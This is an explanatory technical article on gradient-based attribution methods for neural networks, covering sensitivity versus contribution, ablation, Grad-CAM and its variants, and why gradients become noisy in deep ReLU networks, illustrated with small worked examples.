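# Gradient saliency methods for neural network attribution: how they work, why they are noisy, and how they compare with layer-wise relevance propagation

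## What it means to score the parts of a network

Gradient saliency methods estimate which parts of a neural network, or of its input, matter most to a particular output. They give each part an attribution score based on the derivative of the output with respect to that part. Computing all the scores together takes little more work than running the network, and the methods apply to any network whose operations have derivatives, from image classifiers to large language models. The scores are often noisy in deep networks. The two main remedies are averaging many gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which replaces the gradient with rules for dividing the output among the parts that produced it.

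Such scores help people check what a model relies on. Samek, Wiegand and Müller (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system trained to predict a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. It had learned that asthmatic patients with heart problems were at lower risk than healthy people. The data showed this pattern because doctors had kept those patients under strict supervision, but a hospital that used the system to decide on treatment would have caused deaths. Scores also guide pruning, the removal of parts that a task does not need. Butler, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs*, pruned a language model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) and found that the right choice of heads could even improve its results on high-school history questions. Scores can also help trace a model's internal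 computation. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, point out that in many case studies a small part of the network drove a complex behaviour, so finding that part is an early step in explaining the behaviour.

### Units, activations and gradients

Hinton (1989) described neural networks as many simple processing elements, called units, joined by weighted connections, each unit having an activity level. The activity level, now usually called the activation, is the number a unit takes for a given input. A weight is the number attached to a connection. It is set during training and then stays the same for every input. A typical unit, or neuron, multiplies each activation it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and applies a non-linear function to the sum, z. A common choice is the ReLU, max(z, 0), which leaves positive sums unchanged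 and turns negative ones into zero.

From here on, "unit" has a wider sense than Hinton's and means any part of a network that can have a score: an input feature such as a pixel or a word, a neuron, a filter (a set of neurons that apply the same weights at different places in an image), an attention head, or the whole output of a layer.

The output also has to be a single number before anyone can take its derivative. A classifier's last layer produces one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Attribution methods usually explain the logit, because the probability of "car" can rise merely from a fall in the logit for "truck". Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used logits for this reason when they generated images to maximise a class, and got poorer images when they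 tried probabilities.

The derivative of the output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's value changes slightly, with the other inputs or the other units of the same layer held fixed. The gradient is the list of these derivatives, and backpropagation is the standard way to compute it. A forward pass runs the network on the input and stores the activations. A backward pass then works from the output back to the input. At each layer, it multiplies by that layer's own derivatives and sums the results over all the paths that lead to the output. By the time it reaches the input, it has computed the derivative for every unit on the way. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the weights, so every deep-learning library includes it.

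### Sensitivity and contribution

"How much does this unit matter?" has at least two meanings. Sensitivity is how much the output would change if the unit's value changed slightly, which is the derivative. Contribution is how much of the output is owed to the unit's actual value, compared with a stated reference such as zero. The two can disagree even in a model with no non-linearity at all. Take

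f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 10·x₂, at x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0.1.

The output is 3 + 1 = 4.

| Feature | Value | Sensitivity | Contribution, compared with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| x₂ | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |

The output f is ten times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, but x₁ contributes three times as much to it as x₂ does. Both rankings are correct. The sensitivity ranking is useful for choosing which input to adjust slightly to raise f, and the contribution ranking is useful for explaining why f equals 4.

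Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, also illustrate the difference between sensitivity and contribution with an investment example. Their model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, so the next dollar should go into the second. But if the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first contributes $105,000 of the final $115,000 and the second contributes $10,000. (The paper mistakenly prints the last figure as $1,000.) Ancona and colleagues call scores of sensitivity "local" and scores of contribution "global".

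The difference is easier to overlook with images, because both kinds of score look like heat maps. Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, use a car detector to distinguish what makes an image more or less a car from what makes it a car. Samek and colleagues use the example of a rooster partly hidden behind yellow flowers. Changing the flower pixels could uncover more of the bird and raise the "rooster" score, so those pixels can have large derivatives even though yellow flowers aren't evidence of a rooster.

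There is some direct evidence that raw derivatives fail as measures of contribution. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) includes a regression test in which three features had linear effects. The gradient gave each feature a score close to one throughout, which is the correct slope but does not show how far the feature's value had moved any particular prediction.

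Sensitivity also depends on the units of measurement. If we record x₂ in tenths, its value changes from 0.1 to 1 and the function becomes x₁ + x₂. Both derivatives are now 1, whereas before the derivative for x₂ was ten times larger. The contributions are still 3 and 1.

Contribution scores have their own weakness, because they depend on the choice of reference point. Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every such score compares the prediction with a reference, whether or not its user states one. Common choices are all zeros, the average input, a sample from the training data, or a blurred copy of the image. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose x₁ is usually about 2.5 and x₂ about 0, and take those values as the reference in the example above. The contribution of x₁ drops to 0.5 and that of x₂ stays at 1, so x₂ now ranks above x₁. A claim that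 certain units "contribute most" is therefore incomplete unless it includes the reference.

### Ablation and its cost

The direct way to measure a unit's contribution is ablation, which means removing the unit, running the network again and seeing how far the output moves. In the example, setting x₁ to zero takes the output from 4 to 1, a drop of 3, and setting x₂ to zero takes it from 4 to 3, a drop of 1. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) applies this to image classifiers by covering portions of the picture and recording how the classification changes. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) uses a related test for language models, editing the prompt to find out what a model's behaviour depends on.

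Removing a unit usually means setting it to zero or to its average value. If the unit never takes that value in normal operation, part of the measured effect could come from putting the network in an unnatural state. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by substituting the value that the unit takes on another real prompt, a technique called activation patching.

The main drawback is computing time. Each ablation needs its own forward pass, so scoring n units takes n passes, plus one for the intact network. Ancona and colleagues report that some ways of perturbing an image can take hours for a single picture. Language models can take far longer. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neurons in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), counting each neuron once per token. At a thousand forward passes a second, which would be very fast for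 a model of that size, testing them all would take a month, and the result would hold for only that prompt.

Even n passes may not be enough, because units interact. Suppose f = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs equal 1. Removing either input alone changes nothing, because the other still keeps the output at 1. One-at_a-time ablation therefore gives both a score of zero, even though removing both takes the output from 1 to 0. To be sure of catching every such case, we would have to test all 2ⁿ combinations of the n units, which is about a million for 20 units and about a trillion for 40.

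This happens in real models. Butler and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem altered so that one answer was plainly correct. The model chose that answer 8% of the time. A standard method that scores words individually attributed the errors to the word "trolley", but replacing it with "tram" or "streetcar" barely helped. Their method, SPEX, which searches for combinations, identified four words acting together: both occurrences of "trolley", plus "pulling" and "lever". Replacing all four with synonyms almost eliminated the errors. SPEX avoids testing every combination by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves few words. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX still needs tens of thousands of runs of the model, and presents a successor that needs fewer.

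Gradients are appealing because they require fewer passes through the network than ablation. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that gradient methods score all the input features in one or a few forward and backward passes, while ablation needs at least one pass per feature. The difference is even greater for internal units. Kramár and colleagues estimate the effect of patching every internal unit with two forward passes and one backward pass. They then test the top-ranked units directly, which seems sensible because the estimates are imperfect.

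Attribution scores are imperfect. The derivative multiplied by the distance to the reference equals the exact effect of ablation in a linear model, but in a non-linear model it is only an extrapolation from the slope at a single point. A list with one score per unit also cannot represent interactions like the one in max(x₁, x₂). Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the methods they compared, including ablation of single features, can predict the effect of removing every possible subset of features unless the model behaves linearly.

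### The early history

Derivative-based scores for units grew out of attempts to make networks smaller. Around 1989, in *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky defined a unit's relevance as the network's training error without the unit minus its error with it, which is ablation with training error as the output. Computing this exactly required a complete pass through the training set for each unit, so they approximated it. They imagined a gate on every unit, set to 1 in normal use and 0 when the unit is removed, and took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate at 1. The approximation assumes that the slope stays the same between 1 and 0.

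Their tests show how far that assumption can be trusted. In one, the network had four inputs and needed only input A, but input B was correlated with the right answer, and training had given it a weight more than a third as large as A's. The derivative estimate correctly singled out A, at 0.46, and put the other inputs within 0.03 of zero. But A's measured relevance was 5.36, more than ten times the estimate.

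Mozer and Smolensky used a running average of the derivative because it fluctuated strongly during training. They also found that the usual squared error gave misleading scores, because its derivative shrinks towards zero as the output nears its target. In one example network, one hidden unit handled fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. The exception unit scored slightly higher with squared error (0.033 against 0.029), but the fifteen-case unit scored far higher with absolute error (1.49 against 0.17).

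In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla applied the idea to individual weights and called the change in training error from deleting a weight its "saliency". They also thought deleting each weight in turn would be far too laborious, so they estimated the change from derivatives. Training stops at a minimum, where the first derivative of the training error with respect to each weight is close to zero, so they used half the second derivative times the square of the weight. (The derivative of an output with respect to an input is a different quantity and is generally not zero.) On a handwritten-digit recognition network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, the predicted damage matched the actual damage for roughly the first 800 deletions. The two then diverged, partly because the method ignored interactions between weights. With retraining, the network could lose about 1,500 parameters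 and perform almost as well as before.

The idea of contribution is just as old. In 1989 Sanger multiplied a unit's activation by the weight on its connection to the output, and gave the product a sign to show whether it pushed the output towards its target. Shultz and Elman repeat the argument for this in *Analyzing Cross Connected Networks*. A connection contributes little if either its weight or the activation behind it is small, even when the other is large. The linear example was such a case, with a weight of 10 and an activation of 0.1.

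The pruning scores describe a unit's role over a whole training set. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining each case separately, using the gradient of the predicted class probability at that case. They tried it on a model that predicted whether chemical compounds cause mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. Nine of ten substructures known to be toxic had mostly positive derivatives, as expected. Epoxides were among the nine, but their derivative was just below zero in steroids, which agrees with an established finding that steroids are immune to the toxic effect of epoxides. An average over all compounds would have hidden this exception. Baehrens and colleagues also noted that the gradient is zero, and so gives no explanation, where the probability is flat or at its peak.

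Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to deep image networks in 2013. They used a single backward pass to compute the derivative of the class logit with respect to each pixel of a photograph, ranked the pixels by the size of that derivative, and drew the result as a saliency map. The maps could roughly locate objects. In that year's ImageNet localisation challenge they led to an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, although the network was not trained on object positions. Simonyan and colleagues justified the method by starting from a linear model, where they wrote that the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. Applied to x₁ + 10·x₂, that rule ranks x₂ first whatever the two values are. Pixels share a common scale, so the rule is less misleading for images than for the example, but a pixel that equals the reference contributes nothing on its own, however large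 its derivative.

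## Computing gradient scores for inputs and hidden units

Computing gradient scores takes three steps: choosing a single number that the network outputs, running a backward pass from it, and turning the resulting derivatives into scores. The backward pass is standard, but the choice of output and the way derivatives are turned into scores can change which unit ranks highest. Sarpong and Commey point out that users of attribution methods rarely see such choices.

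A small network serves as the example from here on:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

f = 2·h₁ + h₂

The network has two inputs, two hidden neurons, one output and no biases. At x = (2, 1), the hidden activations are h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 3, so f = 5.

### Choosing the number to explain

A classifier offers at least three candidates: the logit z of a class, its probability p, and the difference between the logits of two classes. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, compare the first two by differentiating the softmax. For any input or hidden unit x, the result is

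∂p/∂x = p · (∂z/∂x − Σᵢ pᵢ·∂zᵢ/∂x),

where p and z belong to the chosen class and the sum runs over all classes. The bracket is the unit's effect on the chosen logit minus its average effect on all the logits, weighted by their probabilities.

The gradient of the probability almost vanishes when the network is confident. With two classes, it equals p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit difference, where p is the probability of one class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. It is the same for every unit, so it doesn't change the ranking of units for a single input. But confident predictions contribute little to an average of scores over many inputs.

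The bracket is also the gradient of log p, so scores based on p and on log p differ only by the factor p and rank the units identically for any single input. This probably explains why Lerma and Lucas saw barely any difference between the two in most of their heat maps. The exception was a method that combines gradients from several inputs, where p varies from one input to the next.

The gradients of logits and probabilities can differ much more. A unit that raises every logit by the same amount may have a large logit gradient, but it has no effect on the probabilities. In *Not Just a Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) correct for this by subtracting the average of a unit's final-layer weights across all classes from each of those weights. Without such a correction, logit gradients are easy to manipulate. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model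 Interpretability* (2020) shows that adding the same function of the input to all the logits can change their gradients arbitrarily without changing the training loss. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on an image of a soccer ball, where an alteration of this kind made a logit-based heat map wrong without changing the network's probabilities.

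A difference of two logits is unaffected by this, because anything added to both cancels, and it also avoids the shrinking factor. Logit differences are common in work on language models, where the question is often why the model scored one word above another. The logit for "has" may be high simply because the sentence needs a verb, and subtracting the logit for "have" removes most of that shared effect. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) introduced gradient scores for such differences. For activation patching, which gradients are often used to approximate, *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) recommends including a measure like the logit difference or the log-probability, because most effects add up in logits, while probabilities exaggerate effects near a threshold. In patching experiments on factual recall in GPT-2 XL, *Towards Best Practices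 of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that probability gave more weight than logit difference to the last word-piece of the subject.

Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly because two networks with the same probabilities near an input then get the same map. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, which may work better with logits. When there is an obvious alternative answer, the difference between the two answers' logits seems a better default than a single probability or logit. This difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, so networks with the same probabilities still get the same scores, but the scores explain the output only relative to that alternative.

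### Running the backward pass

The backward pass starts with a derivative of 1 at the chosen output and 0 at any others. In the example, the last layer gives

∂f/∂h₁ = 2 and ∂f/∂h₂ = 1.

Next come the ReLUs. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 if its input was positive in the forward pass and 0 if it was negative. (At exactly zero there is no derivative, and software uses 0 by convention.) Here the inputs to the ReLUs were 1 and 3, so both signals pass through unchanged. The first layer then multiplies them by its weights and adds up the paths to each input:

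∂f/∂x₁ = 2·1 + 1·1 = 3

∂f/∂x₂ = 2·(−1) + 1·1 = −1

*Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) describes two more operations that image networks need. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest activation in each small region, so the backward pass sends the signal to the position that held the maximum. For a convolutional layer, the backward pass applies the layer's filters in transposed form.

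Gradient scores take little compute and are simple to use, because each operation has a fixed derivative, whereas LRP requires the user to choose rules for different kinds of layer. The same backward pass can score very different parts of a model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, lists applications to input words, neurons, attention heads and weight matrices.

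Each number to be explained needs its own backward pass, so maps for 1,000 classes take 1,000 passes. The network must also be in evaluation mode. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) notes that if dropout (randomly switching off units during training) is still active, separate passes go through different versions of the network.

### Turning derivatives into scores

These are the usual scores for an input, with their values in the example. The last row gives the actual drop in f when that input alone is set to zero.

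| Score | Formula | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ | 3 | −1 |
| Absolute gradient | \|∂f/∂xᵢ\| | 3 | 1 |
| Squared gradient | (∂f/∂xᵢ)² | 9 | 1 |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ | 6 | −1 |
| Ablation | f(x) − f(x with xᵢ = 0) | 4 | −1 |

The absolute and squared gradients measure sensitivity and always rank the inputs in the same order, though squaring makes the gaps look wider. Both discard the sign, so those rows show that f responds to x₂ but not that raising x₂ lowers f. Ancona and colleagues left the absolute gradient out of their comparison for this reason.

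Keeping the sign of the gradient isn't enough to separate evidence for an output from evidence against it. At x = (2, −1), f is now 7 and gradient × input is (6, 1), so x₂ now raises the output instead of lowering it, even though the gradient is still (3, −1).

A colour pixel has three derivatives, one per channel, which must be combined into a single score. Simonyan and colleagues took the largest absolute value. Samek and colleagues also tried the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. The two methods can rank pixels differently. A pixel with derivatives (3, −4, 0) scores 4 by the maximum and 5 by the ℓ2 norm, while a pixel with (4.5, 0, 0) scores 4.5 by both. Any norm loses the sign. With gradient × input, the natural choice is to add the three channel scores, as Shrikumar and colleagues did, because the sum keeps a sign.

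Simonyan and colleagues computed ten maps on cropped and mirrored versions of each image and averaged them, so a single backward pass may not reproduce their published maps.

The same problem is larger for words, because a language model represents each word or piece of a word as an embedding, a long list of numbers. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) gives two ways to reduce the derivatives for these numbers to one score: add up their absolute values, or multiply each derivative by the matching number in the embedding and add up the products. If the embedding were (1, 2) and the gradient (4, −2), the first score would be 6 and the second would be 0. The output is sensitive to changes in the embedding, but to first order, setting the whole embedding to zero would not change the output.

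Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient × input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. The table shows that this estimate can be wrong, since it gives x₁ a score of 6 while ablation gives 4. The derivative with respect to x₁ is 3 only while x₁ is above 1. Below that, x₁ − x₂ is negative, so h₁ switches off and the derivative falls to 1. Ancona and colleagues show that ablation equals the input's value times the average derivative as the input rises from zero to that value. Here the average is 2, so ablation gives 2·2 = 4. Gradient × input uses the derivative at the actual input, which is 3, and gives 2·3 = 6.

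Zero also has to be a sensible reference, because a feature with the value zero always gets a score of zero, however much its absence matters. In the DNA models of Shrikumar and colleagues, each position has four inputs, one per letter, with a 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest, so only the letter that is present can get a nonzero score. For images, preprocessing determines what zero means. Simonyan and colleagues trained their network on images centred on zero, so a zero input was the average image rather than a black one. With a different reference value x′ᵢ, the formula becomes (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·∂f/∂xᵢ. With the reference (1, 1), the example scores are 3 and 0, which add up to the difference between f = 5 at the input and f = 2 at the reference.

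Multiplying the gradient by the input also makes the maps look sharper, which was the original reason for doing it. Ancona and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much of this sharpness comes from the image itself, so a crisp outline in such a map is weak evidence that the network used the outline.

### Scoring hidden units

For a hidden unit, the equivalent of gradient × input is activation × gradient, h·∂f/∂h. In the example it reverses the ranking that the gradient gives:

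| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient | Drop in f when the unit is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| h₂ | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The output is twice as sensitive to h₁ as to h₂, but h₂ contributes more because it is three times as active. Activation × gradient exactly matches ablation here because f is linear in h₁ and h₂. In deeper networks, the match is usually approximate.

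The choice of output can reverse this ranking again. Suppose f is the logit of one class and a second class has the logit g = h₂. The difference f − g is then 2·h₁. Activation × gradient gives h₁ a score of 2 and h₂ a score of 0, even though h₂ was the largest contributor to f. Because h₂ adds the same amount to both logits, it doesn't help explain why the first is higher.

Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derive the score from a Taylor expansion. If C is the training loss, setting h to zero changes it to approximately

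C(h = 0) ≈ C(h) − h·∂C/∂h.

The estimate h·∂C/∂h omits a term equal to half of h² times the second derivative of C at some point between 0 and h, so it is least reliable for strongly active units where C is strongly curved. Except for its sign, h·∂C/∂h is the quantity Mozer and Smolensky obtained by differentiating with respect to a gate on the unit.

To rank whole feature maps (the grids of activations that each filter produces across an image), Molchanov and colleagues average activation × gradient over the positions in a map, take the absolute value, and then average over examples. The order of the last two steps matters because if a map scores +3 on one image and −3 on another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3. Once training has converged, the signed scores tend to average to about zero across the data, so a signed average would be little help in choosing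 which maps to keep. Discarding the sign is useful for pruning, because removing a unit that strongly affects the loss in either direction changes what the network does, but it is an error when explaining a single prediction.

They also found that the scale of raw scores varied with the depth of the layer, so they divided each score by the ℓ2 norm of all the scores in its layer. This makes layers easier to compare, but it also gives every layer the same sum of squared scores, so a layer whose units all matter little will look as important as any other. Someone comparing rankings from different papers should check whether each paper used this step.

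### Why the scores add up, and when they don't

In the example, the input scores 6 and −1 add up to 5, which is the output. The hidden scores 2 and 3 do too. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that gradient × input always adds up to the output in a ReLU network without biases. Multiplying the input by a positive number k multiplies the sum inside every neuron by k. No sum changes sign, so the same ReLUs stay on and the output is also multiplied by k:

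f(kx) = k·f(x).

Differentiating both sides with respect to k, and then setting k to 1, gives Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ = f(x).

Biases break this, because they do not grow with the input. Change the second neuron to h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). At (2, 1), h₂ is now 2 and f is 4. Both ReLUs are still on, so the gradient is still (3, −1) and gradient × input still adds up to 5. Comparing with the output at zero doesn't repair the total, since f(0, 0) = 0 and the difference to explain is still 4. What is missing is the bias, −1, times the derivative of f with respect to it, which is 1. Srinivas and Fleuret show that this correction is general:

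f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ·∂f/∂bⱼ.

The bias terms can be large. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales activations using averages from training, also adds biases, and Srinivas and Fleuret observed that these were often much larger than the explicit ones. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which a model using only its bias term still classified more than 30% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, compared with about 1% for guessing among the 100 classes. This is possible because the image determines which ReLUs are on and therefore which biases reach the output.

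FullGrad, a method by Srinivas and Fleuret, adds the bias terms back in as extra maps, one for each filter. The equation above is exact, but the total in the final picture no longer equals the output, because FullGrad takes absolute values and rescales each map before adding them. Srinivas and Fleuret also prove that if a method gives one score per input feature, and the scores depend only on the linear function that applies around the input, then in general the output cannot be recovered from the scores and the input. A linear model with D input features has D weights plus a bias, and D scores that stay the same as the input varies cannot represent D + 1 numbers.

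Even without biases, some operations prevent gradient × input scores from summing to the output. For example, an attention head multiplies attention weights by other activations, and both depend on the input. In the simplest such case, f = x₁·x₂, each input's score is the full product, so the scores add up to twice the output.

Individual scores can be wrong even when their total is correct. The scores 6 and −1 add up to exactly f, but x₁'s score was too high by half compared with ablation.

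### Changing the ReLU step

Two variants alter the backward pass at the ReLU. Deconvolution comes from *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, which used it to show which patterns in an image excite a feature map. Simonyan and colleagues showed that it matches the gradient computation except at the ReLU. The ordinary gradient passes a signal back only if the neuron was on in the forward pass. Deconvolution passes the signal back only if the signal itself is positive, whether or not the neuron was on. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both conditions.

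| Neuron in the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient | Deconvolution | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| On | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Off | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Off | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At (2, 1) all three methods give (3, −1) for the example network, because both neurons are on and both signals are positive. At (1, 2) the neuron h₁ is off, so the gradient and guided backpropagation give (1, 1), but deconvolution still gives (3, −1), as if h₁ were on. Samek and colleagues note that in a network without pooling layers, deconvolution does not depend on the individual image. Springenberg and colleagues found that deconvolution failed completely without the recorded positions of the pooling maxima, whereas guided backpropagation worked well and produced cleaner images.

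The cleaner pictures leave out negative signals. If the output were 2·h₁ − h₂, its value at (2, 1) would be −1 and its gradient would be (1, −3). Guided backpropagation would block the negative signal at h₂ and return (2, −2), ignoring the neuron that made the output negative. Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, not the true gradient. The maps also carry little information about the class. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which the guided backpropagation maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. Guided backpropagation also fails tests in which researchers randomise the network's weights, so it is a poor choice for finding what a network relied on.

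### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues proposed Grad-CAM to get maps that do differ between classes. It stops the backward pass at a late convolutional layer, usually the last, where activations still have positions but tend to respond to larger patterns such as parts of objects. For each feature map Aᵏ in that layer, it averages the derivative of the class logit over all Z positions to get a weight:

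αₖ = (1/Z) · Σ ∂z/∂Aᵏ.

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps the positive part:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖ·Aᵏ).

The final ReLU keeps only regions that raise the class score. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted other objects as well. The resulting map is coarse, 14 by 14 for the networks they used, and must be enlarged to match the image. Computing it takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

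Grad-CAM's averaging step can make it highlight positions that lower the class score. For example, if a single feature map has two positions with activations (4, 1) and derivatives (−1, 3), activation × gradient gives (−4, 3), so the first position lowers the score and the second raises it. Grad-CAM averages the derivatives to 1 and returns (4, 1), which highlights the first position most. Draelos and Carin (2020) identified this problem in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their method, HiResCAM, multiplies each activation by its own derivative and then adds up the feature maps, which is activation × gradient applied position by position. In one of their examples, the Grad-CAM map suggested that a network had recognised a potted plant from the plant alone, while HiResCAM showed that other parts of the image had contributed.

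When a network averages each feature map over all positions just before a final linear layer, the derivatives are the same everywhere in a map, so Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree. If instead one fully connected layer directly follows the last convolutional layer, the HiResCAM scores before any rescaling add up to the class logit minus its bias, and Draelos and Carin prove that the map shows exactly which positions raised the logit. This guarantee does not extend to individual pixels, because each position in the feature maps can depend on a large area of the original image. With more non-linear layers between the feature maps and the output, HiResCAM is a first-order estimate like any other activation × gradient score.

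## Why gradients become noisy in deep non-linear networks

A ReLU network can give two nearly identical inputs the same output but very different gradients. The two-unit network from the previous section, f = 2·ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂), does this close to the line x₁ = x₂:

| Input | f | Gradient | Gradient × input | Drop in f when x₁ or x₂ alone is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1.01) | 2.01 | (1, 1) | (1, 1.01) | 1.00 or −0.99 |
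| (1, 0.99) | 2.01 | (3, −1) | (3, −0.99) | 1.02 or −0.99 |

Between the first input and the second, x₁ − x₂ changes from −0.01 to 0.01, which switches on h₁. The output stays the same because h₁ is still tiny, but h₁ now adds its full slope of (2, −2) to the gradient. The gradient × input score of x₂ changes sign and that of x₁ triples, while the effects of ablation hardly change. Gradient scores can therefore be unstable even when the inputs' contributions barely change.

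In a deep network, many neurons can switch on or off between one input and the next, and the resulting scores look like noise. *SmoothGrad* (2017) illustrates this with a speckled gradient map for the class "gazelle" and describes such maps as typical of raw gradients.

### Linear regions

A ReLU network is linear as long as no neuron switches on or off. Its input space therefore divides into regions, each with its own constant gradient. The example network has four regions, separated by the lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂. The gradient is (3, −1) where both neurons are on, (1, 1) where only h₂ is on, (2, −2) where only h₁ is on, and (0, 0) where neither is.

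The number of regions can grow exponentially with depth, because each new layer can split every region that the earlier layers made. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, describe a known construction that produces a sawtooth function with 2ⁿ teeth from only 3n + 4 neurons. With 34 neurons, the function has 1,024 teeth, and its gradient reverses at the edge of each one. However, adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the network's weights and biases removes much of the pattern.

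Ordinary networks have far fewer regions than this. Hanin and Rolnick proved that with random starting weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, regardless of depth. They also trained fully connected networks on MNIST handwritten digits and counted regions along lines through the origin and a training image. The count started close to the number of neurons, fell slightly early in training, and recovered. Their second 2019 paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, found similar behaviour in two-dimensional slices, even when the networks had to memorise random data. *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (2023) uses a parameterisation that makes a network four neurons wide and d layers deep start with 2ᵈ regions, because gradient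 descent has trouble creating new ones.

Almost any input is still close to a boundary. In the MNIST networks, the average distance to the nearest boundary stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of neurons, or 0.002 to 0.0075 for 200 neurons. Changing each of the 784 pixels by just 0.001 on the same scale moves the input by 0.028, several times as far, although a random change will rarely point straight at the nearest boundary.

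### Shattered gradients

Counting regions shows how often the gradient changes but not by how much. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied the size of the changes to explain why very deep networks are hard to train, but attribution uses the same derivatives.

The simplest networks that Balduzzi and colleagues tested had one input, one output, random weights and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. They computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the plot of these derivatives resembled brown noise, a random walk in which each value is the previous one plus a small random step. This is expected because when the input passes a neuron's threshold, the gradient gains or loses that neuron's contribution and is otherwise unchanged. With 24 layers, the plot resembled white noise, in which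 neighbouring values are unrelated, an effect they called shattering.

They also derived how the correlation between the gradients at two inputs depends on L, the number of layers between the unit and the output. This relationship depends on the architecture. Residual networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Some also multiply each layer's own contribution by a small constant β before adding it.

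| Architecture | Correlation | L = 10 | L = 24 | L = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1/2ᴸ | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Residual | (3/4)ᴸ | 0.06 | 0.001 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Residual with batch normalisation, β = 1 | about 1/(β√L) | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The last formula is only a rough guide when β is small. For 100 layers and β = 0.1 it gives 1, while the exact calculation gives 0.7.

The proof works by counting paths. A gradient is a sum over paths from the unit to the output. Each path adds the product of its weights if every neuron on it is active, and zero otherwise. With random weights centred on zero, the products for different paths are uncorrelated, so the gradients for two inputs are correlated only through the paths that are active for both. Suppose half the neurons in each layer are active for each input, and a quarter are active for both. Then half of the first input's active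 neurons in each layer are also active for the second. A shared path needs a shared neuron in every layer, so over L layers the fraction of the first input's active paths that are also active for the second is (1/2)ᴸ.

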